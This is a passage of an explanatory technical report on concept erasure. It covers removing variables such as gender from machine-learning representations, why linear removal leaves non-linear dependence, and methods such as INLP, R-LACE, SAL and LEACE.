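# Removing information about a variable from representations: linear and non-linear methods

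## What does it mean to remove a variable from a representation?

In machine learning, a representation X is a vector of numbers that describes one example, such as the measurements on a patient, the embedding of a word, or the activations inside a neural network after it has processed a sentence. Representations usually contain information their users don't want. For example, a network that turns biographies into vectors so that a program can sort them by profession also encodes whether each one is about a man or a woman. Removing a variable Z, such as gender, race or the hospital that took a scan, means changing the vectors so that nobody can predict Z from them, while keeping everything else in them as usable as possible. The literature often calls Z a "concept" and its removal "concept erasure".

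Most established methods are linear. They remove the directions in the representation X that correlate with the variable Z, so that a weighted sum of X's coordinates can no longer predict Z. Nonlinear predictors may still succeed, because two variables can be uncorrelated but still depend on each other.

### Gender and profession in a biography

The standard example comes from *Bias in Bios* (De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues, 2019), which collected online biographies and trained classifiers to predict each person's occupation from the text. BERT, a language model, turns a biography into a vector of 768 numbers. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (Saillenfest and Lemberger, 2025) reports that a small neural network trained on these vectors predicts the person's gender with 99.4% accuracy, and a second network predicts their profession with 80.0% accuracy. The task is to lower the accuracy for gender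 without lowering the accuracy for profession.

De-Arteaga and colleagues tried the seemingly simpler approach of deleting gendered words from the text. They removed first names, pronouns and titles such as "mr" and "ms", then trained new classifiers to predict gender on a sample with equal numbers of men and women in every occupation, where random guessing would score 50%. A classifier that used only which words occur scored 65.5%, and a recurrent neural network, which relied on words such as "women", "husband" and "mother", scored 68.2%. So many other words correlate weakly with gender that deleting them all was not feasible, which is why there is interest in changing the vectors instead.

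An eraser is a map e that takes a vector x and returns a new vector e(x) meant to be free of Z. A probe is a classifier or regression trained on the representation to predict Z. The floor is the score achievable without using the vector. For accuracy, the floor is the share of the largest class, here about 54% because slightly more of the biographies are about men. Leakage is the amount by which a probe trained after erasure beats the floor. Utility is how well the new vectors still serve other purposes, here telling a nurse from a surgeon.

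The classifier used to test for removal needs to be trained after erasure, because it can find information that an adversary trained during erasure misses. In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, Elazar and Goldberg (2018) trained text classifiers alongside an adversary that tried to predict the writers' demographics, until the adversary did no better than chance. A new classifier trained afterwards on the same encoded sentences did substantially better than chance.

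Accuracy is also a coarse measure, so zero leakage in accuracy is weaker evidence of removal than it seems. Suppose women make up 49% of the biographies in one region of the vector space and 43% in another. The best guess is "man" in both regions, so accuracy is no higher than it would be without the vector, even though the vector carries some information about gender.

### Why people do this

Fairness is the most common motive. One of the occupation classifiers that De-Arteaga and colleagues built recognised 71% of the male surgeons in the test data and 54.5% of the female ones. Women were 14.6% of the surgeons but only 11.6% of those whom the classifier identified correctly, so a recruiter who relied on it would have made an existing imbalance worse. If the vectors held no trace of gender, no classifier built on them could treat men and women differently on average. (That is a statement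 about overall rates. It does not settle every question of fairness, particularly where gender and profession go together in the data.)

Privacy is a similar reason to remove a variable, but the predictor that will be used is harder to anticipate. A company that shares embeddings of its users' messages may not want to reveal the users' ethnicity, and it can't control what kind of predictor the recipient will train.

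In the empirical sciences, the unwanted variable is often a confounder. If two hospitals use different scanners and one sees sicker patients, a classifier can appear to detect the disease when it is detecting the scanner. The usual remedy is to residualise, which means regressing each feature on Z and keeping only the residuals.

The last motive is to find out what a model relies on. Saillenfest and Lemberger point out that removing a property from a model's internal representation lets a researcher estimate its causal effect on the model's task. For example, a researcher can remove gender from the activations halfway through a network, run the remaining layers, and see whether the output changes. This test can mislead if the erasure is imperfect. The output may stay the same because gender survives in a form that later layers can use, or it may change because the erasure damaged other information.

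### Uncorrelated, equal on average, independent

"No information about Z" has a weak reading and a strong one, and three standard notions from probability tell them apart.

Covariance measures whether two quantities tend to be above their averages together. For one coordinate Xⱼ of the vector,

Cov(Xⱼ, Z) = E[(Xⱼ − E[Xⱼ])(Z − E[Z])],

where E stands for the average over the population. Correlation is the same quantity after rescaling to lie between −1 and 1, so one is zero exactly when the other is (provided both variables vary at all).

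The conditional mean, E[X | Z = z], is the average vector among the examples for which Z has the value z: the average woman's biography, as a point in 768 dimensions, and the average man's. When Z takes only the values 0 and 1, with a share p of ones, there is a simple link to covariance. Writing μ₁ and μ₀ for the two group averages,

Cov(X, Z) = p(1 − p)(μ₁ − μ₀).

A feature has zero covariance with a binary variable exactly when its mean is the same in both groups. With a continuous variable such as age, the covariance can be zero even if the feature's mean changes with the variable. For example, a feature that rises until middle age and then falls can have zero covariance with age.

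Independence asks for much more. X and Z are independent if

P(X ∈ A | Z = z) = P(X ∈ A)

for every region A of the vector space and every value z. In words, the whole distribution of vectors is the same in each group, including its spread, its shape and the way the coordinates vary together. Independence implies equal conditional means, and equal conditional means imply zero covariance. Neither implication runs backwards.

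Each reading can also be stated in terms of predictors. Linear guardedness means that, for any convex loss, such as squared error or logistic loss, no affine predictor of Z (a weighted sum of the coordinates plus a constant) has a lower expected loss on the erased vectors than the best constant guess. Non-linear guardedness extends this to all predictors, and is equivalent to the erased vectors being independent of Z. If some region of the space held a different share of women from the rest, a predictor could lower its expected logistic loss by predicting that share for vectors in the region.

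### The form of the eraser and the predictor it must defeat

In this field, "non-linear" can describe the eraser, which may be a matrix multiplication or a neural network. It can also describe the predictors that should be unable to recover the variable after erasure. These are separate choices, and a paper's title does not always make clear which one it refers to.

*Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (Saillenfest and Lemberger) proposes a linear eraser, LEOPARD, though the probes it is meant to defeat are non-linear. LEOPARD is an orthogonal projection, e(x) = Px, which keeps some directions of the space intact and discards the others. Training picks the directions so that, after projection, the men's vectors and the women's vectors have the same distribution and not merely the same mean. In one configuration, which first applies a closed-form linear eraser called LEACE, the projection keeps 50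 dimensions, and a newly trained neural-network probe then predicts gender with 54.1% accuracy, against a floor of 53.5%. Profession accuracy also falls sharply, from 80.0% to 54.1%, because a projection can only keep or discard a whole direction, including whatever else lies in it.

An eraser can also change the vector non-linearly but protect only against linear predictors. Some erasers use a kernel, a similarity function that acts as an inner product in a much richer set of features, and remove Z linearly among those features. The result is a non-linear function of the original vector. But *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) argues that this protects only against predictors that are linear in that feature space, and that a predictor which finds non-linear patterns there can still recover Z. The paper's own method,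 Obliviator, is non-linear in both senses. It trains neural networks to produce vectors that are statistically independent of Z.

Knowing the form of the eraser, then, does not reveal what it protects against. That depends on the condition the erased vectors actually satisfy.

### The eraser that removes everything

An eraser that maps every input to the same vector, such as all zeros, achieves perfect non-linear guardedness on any dataset without training. For the biographies, this constant vector is independent of gender, but it is also independent of profession, so a profession classifier can do no better than answer "professor" every time and be right about 30% of the time.

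The example is trivial, but it shows why independence cannot be the whole objective. A flexible map trained only to make two groups indistinguishable can do so perfectly by sending every input to the same constant. Saillenfest and Lemberger give this as one reason for restricting themselves to orthogonal projections. In *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) make preserving information about X part of the problem. In the notation used here, they look for the map e that maximises I(X; e(X)) subject to e(X) being independent of Z. I is mutual information, a measure of how much one variable reveals about another, and it is zero when e is constant.

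Researchers cannot measure "everything else" directly, so they use a proxy for utility. If the representations will be used to predict profession, the proxy can be accuracy on that task. If the later use is unknown, researchers use more general checks, such as whether each vector keeps the same neighbours after erasure, or whether a list of other attributes can still be predicted from the vectors. An eraser can pass these checks and still destroy information that they don't cover.

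### The usual test sets

Four collections of data turn up again and again.

- **Bias in Bios** holds 397,340 biographies in 28 occupations, from 118,400 professors down to 1,406 rappers, with gender inferred from the pronouns. The usual exercise is to remove gender and keep occupation.
- **The DIAL tweets** derive from the work of Blodgett, Green and O'Connor (2016), in *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media*, who used the demographics associated with geo-located messages to identify language resembling African-American English. The variable to remove goes by the name of "race", though Simai and colleagues note that the labels are proxies based on dialect, and the information to keep is either the tweet's sentiment or whether it mentions another user.
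- **GloVe** is a set of word vectors, of which the erasure test uses 21,996, labelled male-biased, female-biased or neutral. The labels come from how far each vector extends along a "gender direction", so here Z is itself a linear reading of X.
- **CelebA** consists of photographs of celebrities' faces with 40 yes-or-no attributes, which Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026), in *MANCE*, convert into vectors with the image model CLIP. They remove each attribute in turn and use others as controls, some of them closely entangled with the target: "Male" and "Wearing Lipstick" have a correlation of about 0.8 in absolute value.

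The accuracy a probe can reach by always guessing the most common label differs between versions of the same dataset. In the sentiment version of DIAL that Simai and colleagues use, 63% of the tweets are labeled Standard American English, so a probe accuracy of 63% is no better than guessing. Saillenfest and Lemberger use a version with equal shares of the two labels, where the same score would mean 13 points of leakage.

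### From data repair to "concept erasure"

In *Certifying and removing disparate impact*, Feldman, Friedler and colleagues (2014) defined fairness by what a predictor cannot do, before the idea had a name. They started from the American legal doctrine under which a neutral-looking selection process can still discriminate through its outcomes, and proposed checking the data instead of the process. If nobody can predict the protected attribute from the remaining attributes, a decision based on those attributes cannot have disparate impact. Where prediction was possible, they repaired the data one feature at a time, replacing each value with the value at the same rank in a common "median" distribution. In their invented example, a man with a test score of 500 and a woman with 750 rank equally high within their own groups, so both receive 625. This makes each feature independent of the attribute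 on its own, but not necessarily in combination with others, since two repaired features may still be positively correlated among women and negatively correlated among men.

Two years later the vectors themselves became the target. Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, examined word vectors trained on Google News and found that arithmetic on them reproduced the stereotype in the title. They took the differences between ten pairs such as "she" and "he", extracted the main direction g that these differences share, and subtracted from each gender-neutral word its component along g:

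w ← (w − (w·g)g) / ‖w − (w·g)g‖.

The division restores the vector to length one. Bolukbasi and colleagues applied this step to "nurse" but not to "mother", because they aimed to remove stereotypes and keep definitions. They wanted to reduce bias while keeping the embedding useful, and they described their approach as closer to repairing the data, as Feldman and colleagues had done, than to changing the classifier.

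Subtracting one direction from 300-dimensional word vectors leaves them with no component along it, but a trained predictor may still find the variable in the other 299 dimensions. In 2019, Hila Gonen and Yoav Goldberg reported that this kind of debiasing hides gender bias in word vectors without removing it. In later work on concept erasure, which Akbari and colleagues trace back to fair classification, the test is whether a trained predictor can still recover the variable.

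## Why does dependence survive when correlation is removed?

Linear removal subtracts from each feature the part proportional to Z. When done properly, this sets the covariance between the feature and Z to zero, but it leaves any nonlinear dependence between them unchanged.

### What the projection does

Take n examples. Write one feature as a list of n numbers, x, and the removed variable as another list, z. The goal is to subtract some multiple b of z from x, so that the remainder has no component along z. In symbols,

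z·(x − bz) = 0,

where the dot is the inner product (multiply the lists entry by entry and add up the results). Solving for b gives b = (z·x)/(z·z), so the new feature is

x* = x − (z·x / z·z) z.

The same b also minimizes the length of the remainder, so x* is the residual from a least-squares regression of x on z without an intercept. *Iterative Orthogonal Feature Projection for Diagnosing Bias in Black-Box Models* (Adebayo and Kagal, 2016) uses this formula to remove one input at a time from the data fed to a model under audit.

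A zero inner product is not quite the same as zero covariance. Over the n examples, covariance is the average product minus the product of the averages:

Cov(x*, z) = (z·x*)/n − mean(z) × mean(x*).

The projection makes the first term zero. The second term is zero only if z or x* has mean zero.

Suppose four people have z = (0, 0, 1, 1) and x = (1, 3, 5, 7), so the two groups average 2 and 6. Then b = 12/2 = 6 and x* = (1, 3, −1, 1). The groups now average 2 and 0, so they still differ, but in the opposite direction. Whenever z consists of zeros and ones, b is the average of x in the group with z = 1. The formula subtracts b from every value in that group, which makes its average 0, and leaves the other group unchanged.

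Subtracting the mean from z first fixes this. z becomes (−½, −½, ½, ½), which gives b = 4 and x* = (3, 5, 3, 5), so both groups average 4. Centring x alone doesn't work, and in this example leaves group averages of −2 and 0. A regression with an intercept does the centring automatically, and *LEACE* (Belrose et al., 2023) avoids the problem by working with covariances from the start. Adebayo and Kagal's formula, as printed, omits the centring, so it gives zero covariance only if the data are already centred.

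Everything below assumes centred data and ignores sampling error. In practice, b comes from a particular sample, so the covariance will be only approximately zero on new examples.

### From independence down to zero correlation

Independence implies equal means, and equal means imply zero correlation, but neither converse holds. *Distance Covariance, Independence, and Pairwise Differences* (Raymaekers and Rousseeuw, 2024) gives a textbook counterexample to each converse. This report renames the variables in those examples to X and Z.

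In a bivariate t-distribution that looks like a round normal cloud of points but with heavier tails, X has the same mean at every value of Z but still depends on Z. The mean of X is always 0, while the variance of X when Z = z is (ν + z²)/(ν − 1), where a larger ν makes the tails lighter. With ν = 5, the variance is 1.25 when z is 0 and 3.5 when z is 3, so an extreme value of Z makes an extreme value of X more likely, in either direction.

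Two variables can have zero correlation even when the mean of one changes with the value of the other. Let Z be uniform between −1 and 1, and let X = Z². The covariance is E[Z³], which is zero because the positive and negative values cancel. But Z determines X completely, so the mean of X at Z = z is z². Distance correlation, which ranges from 0 to 1 and is zero only under independence, is about 0.24 for this pair.

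Linear removal can leave three kinds of dependence on Z. A feature's mean can change nonlinearly with Z, the spread or shape of its distribution can change with Z while its mean stays the same, or the dependence can appear only when a predictor combines several features.

### A curved mean

When Z has two values, zero covariance guarantees equal group means. Belrose and colleagues prove the same for any number of categories, provided each category has its own column of zeros and ones.

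The effect of linearly removing a categorical variable depends on how the variable is coded. Suppose three equally large hospitals have the codes 1, 2 and 3, and some feature of their scans averages 0, 1 and 0 respectively. The covariance between the feature and the code is zero, so projecting out the code changes nothing, and a probe can still use the feature to pick out scans from hospital 2. If each hospital has its own column instead, the feature's covariance with hospital 2's column is 2/9, and subtracting the fitted values from a regression on the columns removes the difference between the hospitals' averages.

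Continuous variables such as age have no equally simple fix, and even a non-linear probe can miss a curved mean. Take X = Z² again. If X is 0.25, Z is either 0.5 or −0.5 with equal probability, so the prediction of Z with the lowest squared error is 0, which is also the best guess without X. A neural network trained to predict Z with squared error will therefore not detect the dependence, however large the network is, although one trained to predict the absolute value of Z could be right every time. A test for a continuous variable has to consider functions of Z as well as functions of X.

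### The same mean, a different spread or shape

Let Z be a fair coin and, given Z, let X be normal with mean 0 and a standard deviation of 1 when Z = 0 and 3 when Z = 1.

Since the group means agree, the covariance is zero and b is zero. The projection returns the feature unchanged. But values far from zero are much more common when Z = 1, so the sensible rule is to guess Z = 1 when |x| is large. The best cut-off is where the two densities are equal:

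exp(−x²/2) = (1/3) exp(−x²/18).

Taking logarithms gives x² = (9/4) ln 3, or |x| ≈ 1.57. When Z = 0, X falls between these two values 88% of the time. When Z = 1, it falls outside them 60% of the time. The rule is therefore right about 74% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

The example also shows why equalising means doesn't fully protect against a probe. An eraser equalises the mean of X given Z, which here is 0 for both groups, but a probe estimates Z given X. The probability that Z = 1 still varies with X, from 25% at x = 0 to about 95% at x = 3.

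Even a one-sided threshold does better than chance. Guessing Z = 1 when x exceeds 1.57 and Z = 0 otherwise is right about 62% of the time. Linear guardedness allows this, even though the rule is a linear classifier, because the guarantee covers only convex losses and the error rate is not convex. A logistic regression fitted to this data would give every example a probability of one half, so an auditor who relied on it would miss the threshold.

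Two groups can also have the same mean but differently shaped distributions. Suppose every member of one group has the value 0, while in the other group a quarter have the value 3 and three quarters have the value −1. Both means are 0, but if we draw one member from each group at random, the member of the second group has the lower value 75% of the time. The probability of ranking such a pair correctly is a common classifier score called AUROC. He, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that a linear score can still be informative by this measure when the group means are equal. They add that a linear probe fitted to optimality with logistic loss gets exactly 0.5 on the data used to fit the eraser. That result follows from the construction, so it isn't evidence about what other predictors could do.

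### Features that reveal Z only together

Let S₁ and S₂ be two independent signs, each +1 or −1 with equal probability, and let Z be their product. The covariance of S₁ with Z is

E[S₁ × S₁S₂] = E[S₂] = 0,

since S₁² is always 1. The same holds for S₂. Each sign is in fact fully independent of Z, because knowing S₁ leaves S₂ at even odds and so leaves Z at even odds. Together, the two signs determine Z exactly.

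Examining one feature at a time cannot reveal this dependence, even with non-linear methods. A weighted sum of the two signs also cannot predict Z with a lower squared or logistic loss than a constant. To do better, a predictor has to multiply the signs or do something equivalent, such as checking whether they match.

A simple classifier can exploit the dependence that remains after correlation is removed. *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell, 2022) gives an example with four clusters of points, one in each quadrant of the plane, where neighbouring quadrants have opposite values of Z. The example uses a four-class classifier with one class per quadrant and scores that are linear in the features. The predicted class identifies the quadrant, which determines Z. This works because picking the largest of the four scores is not a linear operation.

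In an example closer to real embeddings, two features are each standard normal among both men and women, but their correlation with each other is 0.8 among women and −0.8 among men. Neither feature alone gives any information about gender. Guessing "woman" when the two have the same sign, and "man" otherwise, is right about 80% of the time if the groups are equally large. A vector of 768 numbers has 295,296 distinct variances and covariances, and equalising the 768 means across groups does not equalise these.

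Some erasers handle differences in covariance in a separate step. The strongest version of Avitan and colleagues' MANCE method starts with LEACE, which removes the difference in means, and then applies a projection that removes the largest differences between the two groups' covariance matrices. It then trains non-linear probes to detect what is left. The second step removes only two directions, so it doesn't fully equalise the covariances, and groups with identical means and covariances can still differ in other ways.

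Feldman and colleagues' repair adjusts one feature at a time, so it can also leave joint dependence. Johndrow and Lum (2017), in *An algorithm for removing sensitive information*, argue that this can't guarantee predictions independent of the attribute, although they grant that the repair worked well in the examples Feldman and colleagues tried. Johndrow and Lum's method adjusts the features in sequence, each conditional on the attribute and the features already adjusted.

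Part of the information needed to recover Z may even lie outside the representation. He and colleagues consider a one-bit representation that is 1 when Z differs from an independent task label and 0 when they agree. If Z and the label are both fair coin flips, the bit is independent of Z, but someone who also knows the label can work out Z with certainty.

### Checking every function

All of these cases fail the same test. X and Z are independent exactly when

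Cov(f(X), g(Z)) = 0 for all bounded functions f and g.

The proof is short. Let f(X) be 1 when X lies in some region A and 0 otherwise, and let g(Z) be 1 when Z lies in some set B and 0 otherwise. Their covariance is

P(X ∈ A and Z ∈ B) − P(X ∈ A) P(Z ∈ B).

If this is zero for every A and B, then X and Z are independent by definition. Conversely, if they are independent, the average of f(X)g(Z) is always the product of the averages of f(X) and g(Z), so the covariance is zero. *Kernel Methods for Measuring Independence* (Gretton, Herbrich and colleagues, 2005) uses a version that only requires checking continuous functions.

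Linear removal guarantees zero correlation between f(X) and g(Z) only when f and g are both linear. (Linear functions are not bounded, but this makes no difference when the data stay within a finite range.) In the example with two standard deviations, f(x) = x² exposes the dependence, because its average is 1 in one group and 9 in the other, and its correlation with Z is about 0.40. In the example with two signs, f has to be their product. For X = Z², f can stay linear, but g has to be something like z².

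When Z has two values, we can ignore g, because any function on two points is a straight line. X is then independent of Z exactly when every bounded function of X has the same average in both groups. *Kernel-based independence and mean independence tests for weakly dependent data* (2026) proves more generally that two variables are independent if and only if every function of one, taken from a rich enough class, has a mean that doesn't depend on the other. Independence therefore means that every transformation of the features has equal means across the groups, whereas a linear eraser equalizes only the means of the features themselves.

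This suggests adding transformations of the features and projecting again. Adebayo and Kagal do this for their audits, reasoning that most black-box models are non-linear, and include logarithms, polynomials and exponentials. But any short list of transformations can miss some dependence. Comparing distances can miss it too. If X and Z are independent, pairs of examples that are far apart in X should be no further apart in Z, on average, than other pairs. Raymaekers and Rousseeuw test this idea with a distribution on four equally likely points (x, z): (−1, 1), (1, 1), (0, 0.6) and (0, −1). The coordinates are uncorrelated, and so are the distances. X and Z are still dependent, because z is always 1 when x is −1 or 1 and never 1 when x is 0.

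Alfréd Rényi proposed in 1959 to measure the dependence between two variables by the largest correlation between any function of one and any function of the other. Searching over every function doesn't work with a finite sample, because a flexible enough function can fit accidental patterns and the maximum is always large. Gretton and colleagues note this problem for covariance and solve it by restricting the search to functions that a kernel generates. With a suitable kernel, the largest covariance is still zero only under independence, but it no longer has to be large in every sample. HSIC, a related kernel measure, makes the same criterion computable.

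### When zero correlation is enough

There is an important exception. If X and Z are jointly normal, zero covariance does imply independence. For a single feature, the distribution of X given Z = z is then normal, with

mean = E[X] + (Cov(X, Z)/Var(Z)) (z − E[Z]),

variance = Var(X) − Cov(X, Z)²/Var(Z).

If a feature and z are jointly Gaussian, the feature's mean given z is linear in z and its variance given z is constant. A normal distribution is determined by its mean and variance, so z can only shift the feature's mean along a line, and the projection removes that shift. The same holds for several features, because their covariances are also the same at every z. *Ultra-marginal Feature Importance* (2022) uses this to justify removing dependence with linear regression, since the residuals are independent of the protected attribute if the two are jointly Gaussian.

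A variable with two values, such as gender as these datasets record it, can't be jointly normal with anything, but a similar condition can hold. If the two groups' vectors have the same distribution apart from a shift, removing the shift makes the distributions identical. Two normal groups meet this condition exactly when they have the same covariance matrix. The groups in the example with standard deviations 1 and 3 don't meet it, so their distributions still differ after the shift is removed.

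Two variables can each be normal without being jointly normal, so plotting each one separately and seeing a bell shape isn't enough to establish joint normality. Let X be standard normal, and let Z equal X or −X depending on a fair coin flip. Z is also standard normal, and it is uncorrelated with X because the cases where Z = X cancel those where Z = −X. But the two are still dependent, since X determines the absolute value of Z. Plotting them together would expose the problem, because every point lies on one of two diagonal lines.

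## What do linear methods do, and what do they guarantee?

Real representations are seldom jointly normal with Z, so a linear eraser usually provides only linear guardedness. That guarantee is still exact, and it is easy to test by checking whether the groups of Z have the same mean vector. The common methods all aim at this condition or something close to it, and they differ mostly in how much they damage the rest of the representation.

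### Why equal means are both enough and necessary

*LEACE* (Belrose et al.) proves that linear guardedness holds exactly when the mean of X is the same in every group of Z.

Suppose the two groups share the mean μ. Take any affine score s(x) = w·x + b and any loss ℓ(s, z) that is convex in the score. By Jensen's inequality, the average of a convex function is at least the function's value at the average, so within each group

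E[ℓ(s(X), z) | Z = z] ≥ ℓ(w·μ + b, z).

The right-hand side is the loss from giving everyone the same score, w·μ + b. So no affine score has a lower expected loss than the best constant.

For the other direction, suppose that no affine score beats the best constant under logistic loss. The best constant assigns everyone the probability p, the overall share of ones. Starting from that constant, move the weights w slightly away from zero. The expected loss then changes at the rate

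E[(p − Z)X] = p E[X] − E[ZX] = −Cov(X, Z).

If any entry of Cov(X, Z) were nonzero, moving the weights slightly in that direction would lower the loss, which contradicts the assumption. So the covariance is zero. Since it equals p(1 − p)(μ₁ − μ₀), the group means are equal.

Belrose and colleagues prove the result for any number of categories. They also show that equal means are equivalent to a fairness condition in which every linear score has the same average in every group. For a continuous Z such as age, zero covariance still ensures that linear predictors do no better than a constant, but only under squared loss.

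The theorem also shows which affine erasers achieve linear guardedness. Let c = Cov(X, Z), the covariances between the features and Z. If e(x) = Px + b, where P is a matrix, then Cov(e(X), Z) = Pc, so the eraser works exactly when Pc = 0. When Z is binary, c is a vector parallel to the difference between the group means, so removing one direction is enough, even in 768 dimensions. When Z has k categories, removing k − 1 directions is enough.

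Many matrices satisfy Pc = 0, and a small example adapted from *LEACE* shows how they differ. Let Z be a fair coin flip, 0 or 1, and let S be an independent random sign, +1 or −1. The features are

x₁ = S + (2Z − 1) and x₂ = S.

This gives four equally likely points: (2, 1) and (0, −1) when Z = 1, and (0, 1) and (−2, −1) when Z = 0. Both features have mean zero overall, their covariance matrix Σ is [[2, 1], [1, 1]], and c = (0.5, 0). Only x₁ correlates with Z, but x₂ still helps predict Z, because x₁ − x₂ is always 2Z − 1.

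### Residualising

Residualising regresses each feature on Z and keeps the residual, with the feature's overall mean added back:

x′ = x − (c / Var(Z)) (z − E[Z]).

When Z is binary, c / Var(Z) equals μ₁ − μ₀, so the formula shifts all the points in each group by the same amount, making the group's mean equal the overall mean. In the example, it subtracts 1 from x₁ when Z = 1 and adds 1 when Z = 0, which leaves (S, S). The mean squared change is 1. Belrose and colleagues prove that no other way of making X uncorrelated with Z has a smaller mean squared change.

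The formula contains z, so whoever applies it must know the value of Z for every vector, including new ones. This is awkward if the aim is to keep Z private, and impossible if nobody recorded Z.

*Post-hoc Orthogonalization for Mitigation of Protected Feature Bias in CXR Embeddings* (Weber, Ingrisch and colleagues, 2023) residualised the embeddings of chest X-rays on the patients' age, sex and race. Before the correction, a logistic regression on one set of embeddings predicted sex with an AUROC of 0.979. Afterwards, the AUROC was 0.507, where 0.5 is chance. The change in average AUROC for diagnosing disease was small, ranging from a 1.4% fall for one set of embeddings to a 1.8% rise for another.

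The score of 0.507 is weaker evidence than it appears. Weber and colleagues tried only linear probes, and they corrected the test embeddings with a new regression on the test patients' own age, sex and race. If that regression includes an intercept, every linear score has the same average for men and women in the test set, whatever weights the probe has learned, so a result near chance was almost certain in advance.

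Residualising can also add information about Z. Code z as +1 or −1, and take a yes-or-no feature, stored as 1 or 0, that equals 1 for 60% of the group with z = +1 and 40% of the other. If the groups are equally large, guessing z from this feature is right 60% of the time. The regression coefficient is 0.1, so residualising subtracts 0.1z, and the feature now takes four values:

- −0.1 or 0.9 when z = +1
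- 0.1 or 1.1 when z = −1.

Both groups now average 0.5, as linear guardedness requires. But a decision tree with cuts at 0, 0.5 and 1 recovers z every time, so a feature that weakly predicted z before the correction now predicts it perfectly. This can happen even if the feature and z are unrelated, because the coefficient estimated from a finite sample is almost never exactly zero, and a shift of 0.001 separates the values just as well as a shift of 0.1. Continuous features are less vulnerable, because the two groups' values still overlap after a small shift.

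Hamdan, Love and colleagues (2023) describe in *Confound-leakage* how removing confounds can itself cause leakage of this kind. *Pitfalls in using ML to predict cognitive function performance* reports a possible case. Its models predicted cognitive test scores slightly better after sex, age and education were removed, although removal should have left them with less information. According to the paper, this improvement is due to confound-leakage, which should occur mainly when the confounders correlate strongly with the target and there are many features. The inference is indirect, since the differences and the dataset were both small.

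An eraser that uses only x can't create information in this way, because no function of X contains more information about Z than X itself. The methods below all need Z for fitting, but afterwards they use only x.

### Searching for the directions: INLP and R-LACE

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced iterative nullspace projection, or INLP. It consists of a loop:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict Z from the vectors. Call its weights w.
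2. Remove the component of every vector along w, that is, replace x with x − (w·x / w·w) w. The classifier's score is now the same for every vector.
3. Train a new classifier on the result, and repeat until new classifiers do no better than guessing the largest class.

INLP uses data to learn which directions to remove, rather than relying on a person's idea of what gender looks like. Removing ten learned directions from GloVe word vectors lowered a linear classifier's accuracy at telling male-biased from female-biased words to 54.4%. Removing ten directions defined by pairs such as "she" and "he" lowered it only to 80.7%. After 35 rounds of INLP, a linear classifier's accuracy fell from 100% to 49.3%, but a small neural network still reached 85.0%.

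INLP can need many rounds because of the directions it picks. Ravfogel and colleagues used 300 classifiers for the 768-dimensional BERT vectors of the biographies, and concluded that dozens to hundreds of orthogonal directions encode gender. But the equal-means theorem shows that removing one direction would have blocked every linear predictor on the data used for fitting.

In the four-point example, a least-squares regression or a maximum-margin classifier has weights proportional to (1, −1), because x₁ − x₂ determines Z. Removing this direction replaces both coordinates with their average, (x₁ + x₂)/2. That average has a mean of 0.5 when Z = 1 and −0.5 when Z = 0, so the groups still differ and INLP needs another round. The second round removes the only direction left and turns every vector into (0, 0), even though removing x₁ alone would have been enough.

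The problem is that a classifier's weights give the best direction for predicting Z from the features, which is generally not the direction in which the group means differ. Here the weights include x₂, which has the same mean in both groups, because subtracting it cancels the noise in x₁.

The choice of linear method can change a scientific conclusion. Belrose and colleagues removed information about 18 part-of-speech categories from one layer of BERT at a time and measured how much worse the model became at filling in missing words. LEACE removed 17 dimensions, while twenty rounds of INLP removed 360 and a classifier could still predict part of speech better than by always guessing the most common category. The model got worse by the largest amount at layer 6 with INLP and at layer 11 with LEACE. A researcher who used only INLP would have placed BERT's use of grammar in the wrong part of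 the network, or at least could not have separated the effect of removing part-of-speech information from the effect of removing hundreds of other dimensions.

A more direct approach is to look for the single projection that hurts linear predictors most. Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, set this up as a game between a predictor with weights θ and an orthogonal projection P that removes k directions:

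min over θ, max over P, of Σₙ ℓ(zₙ, θ·Pxₙ).

The predictor is trained to minimize the loss, and the projection is chosen to maximize it. When the predictor is a linear regression, the exact solution to this game is to remove the direction of c, the covariance between the features and Z. The predictor's squared error then equals the variance of Z, so the features no longer help it predict Z. The paper uses this solution to prove that INLP can remove more directions than necessary.

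For logistic regression, Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues found no such formula. The problem is hard because the set of projections isn't convex, since the average of two projections usually isn't a projection. Their method, R-LACE, therefore searches a larger, convex set of matrices called the Fantope, whose members can shrink a direction partially instead of keeping or deleting it. R-LACE alternates between a gradient step that improves the predictor and one that changes P to increase the predictor's loss. After each step for P, it moves P back to the nearest matrix in the Fantope.

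The equal-means theorem came a year later and makes this search unnecessary for a binary Z. A projection P that removes one direction raises the logistic loss to that of the best constant predictor only if Pc = 0. The only such orthogonal projection is the one that removes c itself, which is also the solution for regression.

### Computing the direction from the covariance: SAL and LEACE

*Gold Doesn't Always Glitter* (Shao, Ziser and Cohen, 2022) presents spectral attribute removal (SAL), which finds the directions to remove without a search. SAL computes a singular value decomposition of the matrix of covariances between every feature of X and every category of Z. This orders the directions of X by how strongly they covary with Z, and SAL projects out the top ones. Removing every direction with non-zero covariance guarantees linear guardedness. Shao and colleagues report that the method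 needs relatively few examples labelled with Z, which is an advantage when the labels are sensitive.

For a binary Z, SAL removes only one direction, the difference between the two group means. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) proposed this simpler version, called Mean Projection, and compared it with 35 rounds of INLP on word vectors. One projection gave comparable protection against linear classifiers and changed fewer of the words' nearest neighbours. INLP scored better on a standard test of biased word associations. But most of its additional effects appeared after it had already achieved linear guarding, so they may come from general damage to the space rather than more thorough removal of gender.

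In the four-point example, SAL and Mean Projection remove the direction of c = (0.5, 0), which turns (x₁, x₂) into (0, x₂). The mean squared change is the average of x₁², which is 2. Residualising gave the same guarantee with a mean squared change of 1.

LEACE gets as close to residualising as a map that doesn't use Z can. It is the affine eraser that satisfies Pc = 0 with the smallest mean squared change. In its general form,

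e(x) = x − W⁺QW(x − E[X]).

W is the whitening matrix, which transforms the data so that its coordinates are uncorrelated and each has variance 1. Q is the orthogonal projection onto the directions that covary with Z after whitening, and W⁺ undoes the whitening. LEACE therefore centres and whitens the vector, isolates the part that covaries with Z, converts that part back to the original units and subtracts it from the original vector.

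When Z is binary and Σ is invertible, the whitening cancels out and the formula becomes simpler:
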